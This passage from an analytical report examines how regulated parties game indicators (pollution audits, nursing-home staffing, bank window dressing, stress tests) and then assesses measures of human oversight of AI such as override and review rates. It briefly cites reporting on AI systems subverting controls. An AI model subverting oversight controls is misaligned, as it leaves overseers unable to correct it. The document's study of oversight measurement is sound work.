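Local governments probably contributed, because they, like factories, face penalties when pollution exceeds the limits. On days when the monitors were running, officials in 346 cities and metropolitan areas were 10 per cent more likely to issue a public warning asking people to pollute less. Industry mattered too, as large gaps were more common in places with many makers of wood products. These firms pollute heavily and often have spare capacity, so they can presumably choose when to run their plants.

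A monitor's operator can also fail to take a scheduled measurement. Mu, Rubin and Zou, in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, compared gaps in the data with local governments' own forecasts of bad air. One monitor in Jersey City took 33 per cent fewer samples on days with a pollution alert. They tested more than 1,300 monitors and found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. This pattern is strong grounds for suspecting that some operators skip measurements deliberately, but it is not proof, because monitors might also break down more often in hot or smoky weather.

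### Nursing homes: self-reports and payroll records

American regulators want nursing-home residents to receive attentive care, but they cannot watch every nurse, so they count staff and hours. Of the cases with good evidence, this is the closest to a rule requiring people to oversee AI. Such a rule could count reviewers or their hours, but its aim would be to have them review attentively. The comparison is an inference, and it is limited because an extra nurse who is distracted can still help a resident eat or wash, whereas a distracted reviewer may add nothing.

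Nursing homes used to report their own staffing for a short period around their annual inspection. Since 2017 they have had to submit daily hours drawn from payroll records, which the government audits. Researchers from Harvard and Vanderbilt compared the two sources for 15,399 homes. They found that 70 per cent of homes had reported more direct-care staffing than their payroll records showed, according to *Staggering 75% of nursing homes almost never meet expected RN staffing levels*, an article in the trade publication McKnight's. The discrepancy was largest at for-profit homes.

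If the differences were random errors, about half the homes would have reported too much, so the figure of 70 per cent suggests a bias. Not all of these homes necessarily lied. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019) explains that the self-reports covered only a narrow period, while payroll data cover the whole year. A home that brought in extra staff for its inspection could have reported them truthfully and still overstated its usual staffing.

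Payroll records also showed how much staffing varies from day to day. *Payroll-Based Staffing Measures for Nursing Homes* (Williams, Zheng and White, 2019) found that staff time averaged 3.85 hours per resident per day, but was 17 per cent lower at weekends than on weekdays. For registered nurses, the most highly trained of the nursing staff, it was 38 per cent lower.

An average can hide days when a nursing home had too few staff, even when every figure is correct. The US health department's inspector general, HHS OIG, found that 7 per cent of nursing homes reported staffing below a federal requirement on at least 30 days in 2018, and another 7 per cent on 16 to 29 days. The government's public star ratings used quarterly averages, so a home with two registered nurses on most days and none on Sundays could have had a good average.

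### Staffing around inspections

State inspectors visit each nursing home about once a year and stay for a few days. A bad result can bring fines, a lower star rating and, in severe cases, the loss of public funding. Inspections are supposed to be unannounced, but a home knows the next one is due within 15 months of the last.

Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, used daily payroll and patient records to compare each home around the time of its inspection with the same home at other times. These were the changes on the day of the largest response.

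| Measure | Change from normal |
|---|---|
| Hours worked by nurses | +8.0% |
| Hours worked by nurse assistants | +3.4% |
| Hours worked by all staff | +5.9% |
| New admissions | −9% |
| Temporary discharges | +4.3% |

Staff hours fell back to normal, or slightly below, the day after the inspection ended. Most of the extra nursing hours came from existing employees, who seem to have worked additional shifts.

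A discharge is temporary if the patient returns to a nursing home within two weeks. Nearly all the patients in the extra temporary discharges went to hospital and came back to the same home. Sending patients away raises the ratio of staff to residents without adding staff. The increase was small, about one extra discharge per hundred homes on the peak day, but it matters if the hospital stays were unnecessary.

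False payroll entries probably don't explain the extra hours. Homes submit the data after the quarter ends, too late for inspectors to see it, and inspectors can count the staff on duty themselves. A better objection is that inspections create work, such as answering questions and finding documents. That might explain some of the administrators' extra hours, but not why vaccination rates also rose or why homes sent more patients to hospital.

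It is less certain whether homes prepared in advance, because the government reliably records only when inspections end, not when they start. Discharges and vaccinations peaked earlier than staffing did, which would make sense if some homes knew inspectors were coming. Staff hours rose more at for-profit homes, at homes with poor earlier ratings and in areas with more nurses available, so both the incentive and the means to respond seem to matter.

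The inspection ratings still contained useful information. Healthier patients may choose better homes, so Chen and Dillender compared patients who lived closer to a highly rated home with patients who lived closer to a poorly rated one. They estimated that going to a highly rated home reduced the chance of dying within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points, or about 5 per cent. The ratings predicted deaths better among homes that changed their staffing less for the inspection.

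The ratings therefore work better for ranking homes than for deciding whether a home meets a standard. If every home looks 6 per cent better than usual during an inspection, a family can still use the results to choose between two homes. But a regulator that acts only when a home falls below a fixed threshold will miss homes that meet it only during the inspection.

### Minimum hours and cheaper staff

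A payroll system makes it harder for a nursing home to invent hours, but the home can still choose which staff work them. Chen and Dillender give median pay of $41.40 an hour for registered nurses and $18.40 for nurse assistants. If a rule requires a home to add 20 nursing hours a day and counts all nursing staff equally, the added wages would be $828 a day for registered nurses or $368 for nurse assistants.

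*Intended and Unintended Consequences of Minimum Staffing Standards for Nursing Homes* (Chen and Grabowski, 2015) examined the effects of minimum nursing hours in California and Ohio. Total nursing hours per resident rose by 5 per cent on average, but professional nurses made up a smaller share of the staff. Homes also cut indirect-care staff, whom the rule didn't count. If nurse assistants then took over some of the indirect-care work, the extra nursing hours would overstate the extra care.

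Even so, the rules seem to have helped. Chen and Grabowski found fewer citations for severe deficiencies and improvements in certain conditions that require intensive nursing. The citations are weaker evidence because homes can prepare for the inspections that produce them. The health improvements suggest that more staff hours did some good even with a less skilled mix of staff. According to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, a March 2026 study of state staffing minimums between 2010 and 2023 also found that staffing rose, with little effect on homes' finances or closures.

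Legislators can make the same substitution by changing which hours count toward a requirement. *Reducing minimum direct care staffing requirements in Florida nursing homes* (Peterson and Jester, 2025) describes a 2022 law that kept the required total at 3.6 hours of care per resident per day but cut the share certified nursing assistants must provide from 2.5 hours to 2. The law let other staff, such as feeding assistants, supply 0.6 hours, a change that a regulator looking only at the total would not see.

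Total hours also don't show how well the staff know the residents. A nurse who has looked after the same people for a year is more likely than one on a first shift to notice that a resident is unusually quiet, but the payroll records count their hours equally. *Invisible staffing churn in nursing homes*, published in April 2026, reports that the government's turnover measures miss a growing number of short-term workers.

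## What happened when regulators changed how they measure

The regulators in these studies mostly kept their measurements the same while firms adapted to them. Changing the measurement tests for gaming more directly. Figures that firms haven't gamed should stay about the same under a new method, while gamed figures should jump as soon as the old tactics stop working. If firms then find it cheaper to reduce the risk than to disguise it, the risk itself should fall.

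### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial of this kind in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute had been required to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured a list of pollutants and sent the results to the state's pollution control board. The scheme looked strict on paper, because no auditor could serve the same factory for more than three years in a row and the board could strike off any auditor who filed a false report.

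Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. A proper audit of a textile factory cost roughly $800, mostly for travel, sampling and laboratory work. Factories paid about $480 on average, and some auditors reportedly charged as little as $200. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

The trial covered 473 factories, most of them textile plants, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 under the old system and changed four things for the other 233:

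- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, so it could no longer shop around for a lenient one.
- They paid the auditors a flat $900 per audit from a central fund.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew the odds of such a back-check, but nobody announced the visits.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter $700.

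Near the end of the trial, the colleges also made surprise back-checks at factories under the old system. The researchers then had both an auditor's figure and an independent one for the same pollutants in both groups. The first two rows below combine the paper's regression estimates, so they are approximate.

| Share of readings | Old system: auditors | Old system: back-checks | New system: auditors | New system: back-checks |
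|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, all pollutants | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |
| Just within it (75–100% of the limit), all pollutants | 37% | 10% | 18% | 9% |
| Just within it, particles from boilers | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported boiler particle readings just below the legal limit for nearly three-quarters of factories. The back-checks found no such cluster, and 59 per cent of their readings were above the limit, which rules out the possibility that factories had cleaned up exactly as much as the law required. The back-checks also found more very low readings than the audits did, so the false reports sometimes overstated pollution. Some auditors apparently found it easier to write down a figure slightly below the limit than to measure a clean factory.

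The new system removed about 80 per cent of the false reports of compliance, but auditors still reported twice as many readings just inside the limit as the back-checkers did.

Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year, and 15 did in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at a factory under the new system than at one under the old system. Because each firm's skill and honesty were the same in both places, the difference must come from the terms on which the firms worked, not from the new system attracting better auditors.

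Auditors arranged their visits in advance under both systems, so a factory could run its filters for the day of the visit. An honest auditor would then record less pollution than a surprise back-check would. Factories that could no longer influence their auditor had more reason to run their filters for the visit, which probably made the new system look slightly less effective than it was.

### Real reductions at the dirtiest factories

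About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. The reduction was 0.30 for water pollutants, while the change in air pollutants was too small to distinguish from zero. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system accounted for part of the gap. Capping the highest 1 per cent of readings lowers the overall reduction to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings were genuine because these factories had long records of violations.

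So more truthful measurement led to a real response, but the share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. The improvement seems to have come almost entirely from the dirtiest factories, most of which remained above the limit.

The board's own records suggest why. The board cut off a factory's power or threatened to close it in fewer than 10 per cent of cases when the reading for a violation was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70 per cent when it was more than ten times the limit. The threshold that mattered to a factory owner was therefore well above the published one. Once the auditor stopped hiding the problem, an owner at eight times the limit had much more reason to clean up than an owner at 1.3 times the limit.

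Biochemical oxygen demand, one of the water pollutants, measures how much oxygen the waste will use up in a river. The limit was 30 milligrams per litre, but factories whose waste received no further treatment averaged 191, with a standard deviation of 203. A cut of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams per litre. That would be worthwhile for the river, but the average at these factories would still be almost five times the limit.

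The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Bonuses for accuracy probably helped. Reported pollution under the new system fell through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began. But every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time, so this is a before-and-after comparison, not randomised evidence.

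The parts of the reform also probably depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing figures. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300. They warn that two years is a short time and that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

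### Automated air monitors in China

China has tried to take people out of pollution reporting altogether. A discussant of *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026), a paper about Chinese pollution control, describes the change. Until about 2012, cities themselves reported how many "blue sky days" they had, meaning days when an air pollution index stayed within a set limit. An earlier study found bunching at that limit. From 2013, the government built a national network of about 1,500 automated stations in 367 cities, alongside new pollution targets.

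Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, studied what happened to reported levels of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, when monitoring became automatic. They used a regression discontinuity design. This means estimating the level of pollution just before and just after a particular date, and treating the jump as the effect of whatever changed on that date:

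effect = reported level just after automation − reported level just before

They made 654 such comparisons and found an immediate and lasting increase of 35 per cent. A station that had been reporting 100 micrograms per cubic metre would have reported 135 after the change, so the old figures were about 26 per cent below the new ones.

The air itself probably did not become a third dirtier overnight. Cities switched to automated monitoring on different days, so a single national cause, such as a cold spell or a holiday, is unlikely to explain the jump. This evidence is still weaker than the Gujarat trial, because the dates were not chosen at random and automation changed the instruments as well as the people who controlled them. If the old equipment gave lower readings, even a city that reported honestly would have seen a jump. To separate manipulation from the change in equipment, researchers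 would need to test whether the jump was larger where officials had more to lose from bad figures.

Whatever caused the low figures, they also affected how people protected themselves from pollution. After automation, people searched online more often for face masks and air filters, and such searches strongly predict purchases. Greenstone and colleagues conclude that people had been protecting themselves too little because they relied on poor information.

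Automation did not permanently solve the problem. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* examines a later reform that assigned outside monitors to the work. According to the discussant, new business ties with those monitors, formed through procurement, led to under-reporting and then to weaker enforcement. After the transactions, reported pollution at the stations fell, and so did enforcement action against polluting firms nearby. Cleaner air could also explain both declines, so the argument depends on showing that the reports understated pollution. The alleged capture closely resembles the danger that Duflo and colleagues had in mind. Because the ties formed after the reform, a check for conflicts of interest at the outset would have missed them.

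### Averages instead of single dates

Back-checks and automatic instruments help against false figures. They do much less about window dressing, where the figure for the reporting date is correct. The usual remedy is to measure on more days and take an average. If a bank cuts a position briefly and then restores it,

fall in the annual average = size of cut × days it lasts ÷ days in the year

If a bank lowers a position by 10 for five of the year's 250 business days, its annual average falls by 10 × 5 ÷ 250, or 0.2. Under a year-end measurement, the same reduction would lower its reported figure by the full 10.

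Banks can manipulate an average more easily when it covers fewer dates, because they can shrink temporarily for each one. The table shows a hypothetical bank that shrinks by 10 for five business days each time.

| What the regulator averages | Reported fall if the bank shrinks only at year-end | Reported fall if it shrinks at every measurement date | True fall in its daily average in the second case |
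|---|---|---|---|
| One year-end figure | 10 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Four quarter-end figures | 2.5 | 10 | 0.8 |
| Twelve month-end figures | 0.8 | 10 | 2.4 |
| Every business day | 0.2 | 10 | 10 |

Quarter-end averaging might change little for repo, even though it looks like a fourfold improvement, because large euro-area banks already cut their repo at the end of every quarter. With month-end averaging, a bank would have to shrink for 60 business days a year to game every measurement, and would lose much more business. Daily averaging is the only method that always makes the reported fall match the true one.

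The hypothetical bank avoided a higher surcharge by briefly cutting its derivatives by a fifth. Under daily averaging, a five-day cut of that size would lower its score of 233 by only about 0.1. To get below 230, the bank would have to keep its derivatives a fifth lower for about seven months of the year. That would no longer be window dressing in the ordinary sense, because its derivatives book would be smaller for most of the year.

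Averaging does not prevent other cosmetic responses, such as reclassifying an asset. An average also reacts slowly. A bank that doubled in size in October would report an average for the year only about a quarter above its old level.

Regulators had already partly applied averaging to the leverage ratio. In June 2019 the Basel Committee decided that banks should publish a version of the ratio based on daily average repo, alongside the quarter-end version. The minimum requirement still applied to the quarter-end figure, so a bank could still meet it by shrinking for a few days, but investors and supervisors would be able to see the gap between the two figures. The transaction data used by Bassi and colleagues end in June 2021, too early to show whether this disclosure changed banks' behavior. The better evidence for averaging still comes from comparing quarter-end repo cuts in countries with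 and without daily averaging.

### New rules for the surcharge on large banks

In its proposal against window dressing in the G-SIB framework, the Basel Committee considered averages of month-end, quarter-end and daily figures. It preferred daily averages, according to Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets*. In their reply disputing the evidence of window dressing, GFMA, IIF and ISDA also asked that any new framework be a minimum standard, and that countries settle their own approach to averaging only after the Committee had finished. The Committee published its final amendments on 16 October 2026 and began consulting the same day on a review of the whole scoring method.

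In March 2026, the US Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026) proposed that banks calculate certain indicators as an annual average of daily or monthly values instead of taking them from a single date. One stated aim was to reduce the incentive to make temporary adjustments at year-end. The proposal replaced one from 2023, which the Federal Reserve withdrew.

American G-SIBs calculate two scores and hold whichever surcharge is higher. The first score is essentially the Basel one. The second leaves out substitutability and adds a measure of short-term wholesale funding (borrowing from financial markets that lenders can quickly withdraw). It also multiplies most indicators by fixed numbers instead of dividing them by a global total. Under the second method, a bank can't move up a band just because its rivals shrank in December.

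But fixed numbers become outdated. The current ones are based on global totals for 2012 and 2013. If a bank's activities grow by 3 per cent a year for ten years, in line with the economy, a score of 200 from those activities rises to 269, and the bank moves up a band without becoming more important. The Federal Reserve proposed to adjust the numbers once and then update them each year for economic growth and inflation.

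The current funding measure is flawed because a bank can lower this part of its score by taking on more risk. The measure divides the bank's weighted short-term funding by its risk-weighted assets and multiplies the result by 350. A bank with $200 billion of such funding and $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets gets 70 points. If it takes on more risk and its risk-weighted assets rise to $1,250 billion, it gets only 56. The proposal would drop the division and use the amount of funding itself.

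The Federal Reserve also proposed narrower bands for the second score, so that crossing a threshold would cost less. In the simple notch model, splitting one large step into small ones discouraged large reductions in readings but left the average reduction unchanged. Averaging raises the cost of managing the indicator, which is the other part of the formula. If it multiplied that cost by 25, the average reduction would fall to a twenty-fifth of its old level. Adding the five narrow bands from the earlier example would cut the largest worthwhile reduction from 4 points to less than 0.4. The multiplier of 25 is only an illustration, but the example shows why the two changes are more useful together than either is alone.

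EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reported on 1 December 2026 that the Federal Reserve was preparing to complete the rule, and that Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, said completion would make it easier for banks to plan. The reforms could affect more than window dressing. Six banks face a higher surcharge under the American rules than under Basel's, and the reforms could shrink that gap, which is the widest on record according to *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* (Walker, 2026).

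If the new rule resembles the proposal, American banks will get different multipliers, a different funding measure, narrower bands and averaged data all at once, which will make the effect of averaging hard to isolate. The Gujarat reform also combined several changes, but it had a control group. A smaller December dip at American banks might mean that averaging had worked, or only that banks had moved further from a threshold and no longer needed to shrink. If other countries adopt the Basel amendments on different dates and leave their bands unchanged, comparing their banks before and after should be more informative.

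### Whether to hide the regulator's model

Regulators can also make an indicator harder to manage by keeping firms from knowing exactly how it is calculated. The longest argument about this concerns bank stress tests, which estimate how much a bank would lose in a severe recession. Money and Banking's *Transparent stress tests?* divides a test into scenarios, which are assumed paths for unemployment, interest rates, asset prices and other variables, and models, which turn those paths into losses on what the bank owns. In the United States, the results affect how much capital large banks must hold, so these banks have a reason to lower their predicted losses, and they know how to do so if they know the model.

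Suppose the regulator's model predicts that banks would lose 10 per cent on office mortgages and 6 per cent on hotel mortgages, although the true figure for both is 8 per cent. A bank that has seen the model can replace $50 billion of office loans with hotel loans, which lowers its predicted loss by $2 billion but leaves its true loss unchanged. If every large bank does this, they will all be heavily exposed to hotels, and the model's error will have made the banking system less diverse.

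Keeping a stress-test model secret prevents banks from gaming it, but *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) shows that banks may then avoid socially useful investments for fear of failing a test they can't predict. For example, a bank might expect to earn $200 million by lending to small businesses, but believe there is a 20 per cent chance that these loans would make it fail the test, at a cost of $2 billion. The expected cost of failure is $400 million, so the bank does not lend, even if it would in fact have passed.

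The regulator could keep the model secret and make the test easier to pass. If the chance of failure dropped to 5 per cent, the expected cost would be $100 million and the bank would lend. But an easier test also passes some banks that have too little capital. Leitner and Williams find that revealing some information can still be the best policy, for example when banks have a strong appetite for risk or when capital shortfalls do little damage, which makes gaming less harmful. The best amount of disclosure in their model depends on facts about banks that a regulator can only estimate, so the model doesn't support complete secrecy or complete openness as a general rule.

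Besides better lending, another argument for publishing the model is public confidence. Guynn, in a paper on stress testing available from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, argues that secrecy weakens confidence in supervision and will eventually undermine the Federal Reserve's political legitimacy and independence. Guynn would have the Federal Reserve disclose everything about its stress tests except where secrecy prevents a specific, serious and immediate harm, such as a financial panic, or encourages firms to share proprietary information voluntarily. A bank that must raise billions of dollars because of a calculation can reasonably ask to see it. Outside experts can also find mistakes in a published model, such as one that makes hotel loans look safer than they are.

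I find the accountability argument strong, but it doesn't resolve the worry about gaming. The Gujarat trial suggests one way to address both. Everyone there knew the pollution limits and the 20 per cent chance of a back-check, and only the timing of the visits was secret. Simulated audits by He led to similar advice. It is harder to separate the public part from the secret part in stress tests, because the model is a large part of the standard. An unpredictable scenario could have some of the same effect as secret timing. If a bank knows how the model treats hotel loans but not whether the next test will assume a collapse in travel, switching from office loans to hotel loans becomes risky.

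The Federal Reserve has become more open about its stress tests in stages. According to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), a blog post about the research, it published only a broad description of its models until 2018. From 2019 it gave more detail on certain equations and important variables, and showed how the models treated hypothetical loan portfolios, but it still did not disclose the models in full. On 30 September 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) finalised further changes intended to make the test more transparent and publicly accountable, and to reduce volatility in the capital requirements based on it.

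The effects of that decision are not yet known. If banks use the extra information to game the test, their lending should grow fastest where the model predicts unusually low losses, especially at banks with little capital to spare. But some of this growth would be welcome, because banks may also start making useful loans they had avoided out of uncertainty. Telling the two apart would require comparing the model's predictions with banks' later losses on the new loans, much as Behn and colleagues did for German banks. That could take many years because the predictions are for severe recessions, which are rare.

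## What existing measures of human oversight of AI show

Attentive human oversight is hard to observe, and so is the damage a bank would do if it failed. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task, and judge it by how much it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. A regulator would probably ask for the number of reviewers, minutes of review and corrections, because a company can count these more easily than the harms its reviewers prevented.

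Five human-oversight indicators of this kind are fairly easy to collect.

| Indicator | What it counts | What it should capture | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review rate | Share of AI outputs or decisions that a person examines | Coverage | People may examine the wrong cases, or barely look |
| Override rate | Share of examined outputs that the person changes or rejects | Independent judgement | A low rate may mean a good system or an inattentive reviewer |
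| Time per review | Minutes or seconds spent on each output | Attention | Slow software and open browser tabs also take time |
| Reviewers per volume of decisions | Staff available for every thousand decisions, say | Capacity | Staff may lack the skill or authority to intervene |
| Share of decisions made without a person | Decisions that take effect with no human involvement | How much escapes human judgement | A person may do no more than click "approve" |

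### Why the override rate is ambiguous

Suppose that an AI system makes errors in a share *e* of its outputs. A reviewer examines all of them, catches a share *d* of the errors, and wrongly rejects a share *f* of the correct outputs. Then

override rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Three very different situations can produce the same rate.

| | Accurate system, careful reviewer | Poor system, inattentive reviewer | Accurate system, random rejections |
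|---|---|---|---|
| AI error rate (*e*) | 2% | 10% | 2% |
| Errors caught (*d*) | 100% | 20% | 2% |
| Correct outputs rejected (*f*) | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Outputs with an uncaught error | 0% | 8% | 2% |

A regulator who wanted a higher override rate would encourage worse systems or more needless corrections, while one who wanted a lower rate would encourage reviewers to agree with the system.

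The override rate is more informative when compared with a separate estimate of the system's error rate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for overseeing AI that writes and tests software, recommends this comparison and argues that someone who never overrides a system known to make errors isn't really reviewing. The argument holds only if the person has reviewed enough outputs. If a system errs 1 per cent of the time, there is a 37 per cent chance that 100 outputs contain no errors, so a reviewer with no overrides may have done the job perfectly. Over 1,000 outputs, the chance is below one in 20,000.

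The framework also recommends planting known faults among the outputs and recording how many the reviewer finds. Suppose reviewers catch 60 per cent of the planted faults and correct real errors in 3 per cent of outputs. The system's true error rate is then about 5 per cent, and about 2 per cent of outputs still contain an error after review. This estimate is reliable only if the planted faults are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

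### Coverage, time and staffing

The review rate does not reflect which outputs people examine. If 50 of 1,000 outputs contain errors, a reviewer who picks 300 at random will see about 15 of the errors, while one who picks the 300 most doubtful outputs might see 45. The review rate is 30 per cent in both cases.

The share of work that people need to review also varies between systems. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same 76 per cent reliability, one needed people to review 39.2 per cent of its work and the other 29.6 per cent. A legal minimum of 35 per cent would have been too low for the first system and higher than necessary for the second.

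Examining everything can leave little time for each item. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases or learning where the AI tended to go wrong. These are participants' impressions, not counts of errors caught, so they don't establish that selective checking works better. But anyone who adopted it would have a lower review rate and a longer time per review.

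A longer review isn't necessarily a good one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw an AI system that wrote code. They felt confident but missed defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have exposed the defects.

Time, staffing and coverage depend on one another:

time per review = reviewers × working time each ÷ (decisions × review rate)

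Suppose a company says that people review all 10,000 decisions its AI system makes each day. If it has five reviewers who each have 400 minutes a day for the task, they can spend an average of 12 seconds on each decision. Spending two minutes on each would take 50 reviewers. A regulator who collected these figures could at least spot claims that can't all be true.

Staffing ratios don't measure declines in reviewers' attention or skill. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how repeated approval requests wear people down until they approve by reflex, possibly long before any failure reveals it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing a system erodes the skills needed to oversee it. A company could therefore keep the same number of reviewers while they became worse at finding mistakes. Nursing-home payroll records have a similar limitation,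 since they count a distracted nurse's hours in full.

Even the share of decisions made without a person, which seems the easiest measure to interpret, can rise without adding risk, because automation is sometimes the safer choice. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* favours automation for actions that are easy to undo and that an independent tool can check, such as temporarily blocking a suspicious internet connection. It argues that carefully auditing a sample of actions catches more mistakes than having a person approve every one when the volume is high. A company that automates 90 per cent of its decisions may be safer than one that automates 10 per cent, if the first automates only reversible decisions and the second automates irreversible ones too.

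### Recent proposals for better measures

Researchers have responded by proposing measures that more directly track whether oversight works. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI system's, so that a disagreement reflects two separate opinions. An ordinary override rate may be low because reviewers anchor on the system's answer. The paper also suggests periodically testing reviewers without AI assistance, and timing how long it takes to halt the system in a drill.

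Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, want to track the oversight gap at AI companies that use AI to do their own research. This gap is the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Hiring more reviewers increases a company's capacity for oversight, but the company may not use that capacity, because of cost or negligence. The gap can widen even when every measure of human effort stays the same, for example if AI systems start producing ten times as many experiments.

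Chan and colleagues propose metrics that include how researchers spend their time, how often AI makes high-stakes decisions, and retrospective checks of how effective oversight was. They consider the retrospective checks the most laborious of their oversight metrics for companies to collect, and leave them off their list of promising candidates for confidential reporting to governments. The list does include incidents in which AI systems subvert controls. Governments would therefore learn about the most alarming failures but not how many ordinary defects got past human review. Chan and colleagues also say policymakers may have to decide on compulsory minimum levels of human involvement in AI research.

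### What the law requires

No known law sets a numerical minimum or maximum for any of the five indicators. The main European rules describe what human involvement should achieve but do not specify how much is required.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard its output, stop it, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so there is no record yet of how companies comply.

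The one relevant number in the Act applies when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Legislators can waive this in policing, migration, border control and asylum cases where they consider it disproportionate. If each person independently catches 80 per cent of false matches, only 4 per cent get past both, compared with 20 per cent if the second person simply follows the first. When Gaube and colleagues tried out a template for documenting oversight on a hiring system, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other.

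Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. Companies therefore have a reason to add human involvement, since it can take a decision outside the restriction. Guidance from European data protection authorities warns companies against fabricating human involvement, and treats a decision as solely automated if a person routinely applies the machine's result without influencing it.

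In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company that calculated scores for banks. Bank staff formally decided on each loan, but a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision when the bank drew strongly on it. In effect, an extremely low override rate was evidence that the human decision was a formality. The court did not say how often staff would have to depart from the score before calculating it no longer counted as an automated decision.

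### Four existing cases

In four settings, organisations already report human involvement or have legal duties that depend on it.

| Setting | What someone counts or declares | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| New York City employers | How much a hiring tool influences decisions | Whether the employer must publish a bias audit |
| US health insurers | A doctor's sign-off | Whether the insurer may refuse to pay for care as medically unnecessary |
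| Self-driving test cars in California | Occasions when automated driving ends and a person takes over | The company's figures in a public annual report |
| Online platforms in the EU | Whether a moderation decision was automated | The platform's entries in a public database |

### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires employers to commission an annual bias audit of certain automated hiring and promotion tools, publish a summary and notify candidates. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones.

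Two employers with identical software can have different duties, depending on how they describe their decisions. Suppose an employer ranks applicants by a score that gives 45 per cent weight to the tool's rating and 55 per cent to a recruiter's, each out of 100. If the tool's ratings range from 20 to 95 while the recruiter gives nearly everyone between 70 and 74, the tool can separate two applicants by almost 34 points and the recruiter by about two. The tool's ratings then determine nearly every ranking, but the employer can still argue that the law, read literally, doesn't apply because the recruiter's rating has more weight.

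For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had published an audit. When the researchers contacted employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them.

These figures don't show how many employers broke the law, because an outsider can't tell whether an employer with no published audit uses no such tool, has decided that its tool is out of scope, or is ignoring the law. Some companies stated in their notices that they did not rely solely on automated tools, which isn't enough for an exemption. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs. That is a real change in behaviour, but it doesn't show whether applicants were treated more fairly.

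The published audits contain a stronger hint of gaming. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate for any group, so if a tool selects 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employers treat 0.8 as a warning line because a lower ratio can lead to a discrimination claim. Local Law 144 sets no such line, and the city agency that enforces it, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), confirmed in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that the law doesn't require employers to act on the results. Yet only nine of the 386 ratios in *Null Compliance* were below 0.8.

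Auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below the threshold. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. Clients had a financial reason to withhold bad results, since failing to publish could cost at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, while evidence of discrimination could lead to a far more expensive lawsuit. Selective publication is the most likely explanation for the high ratios in published audits, but unusually fair tools or faulty measurements could also produce them, and the researchers couldn't see the missing reports.

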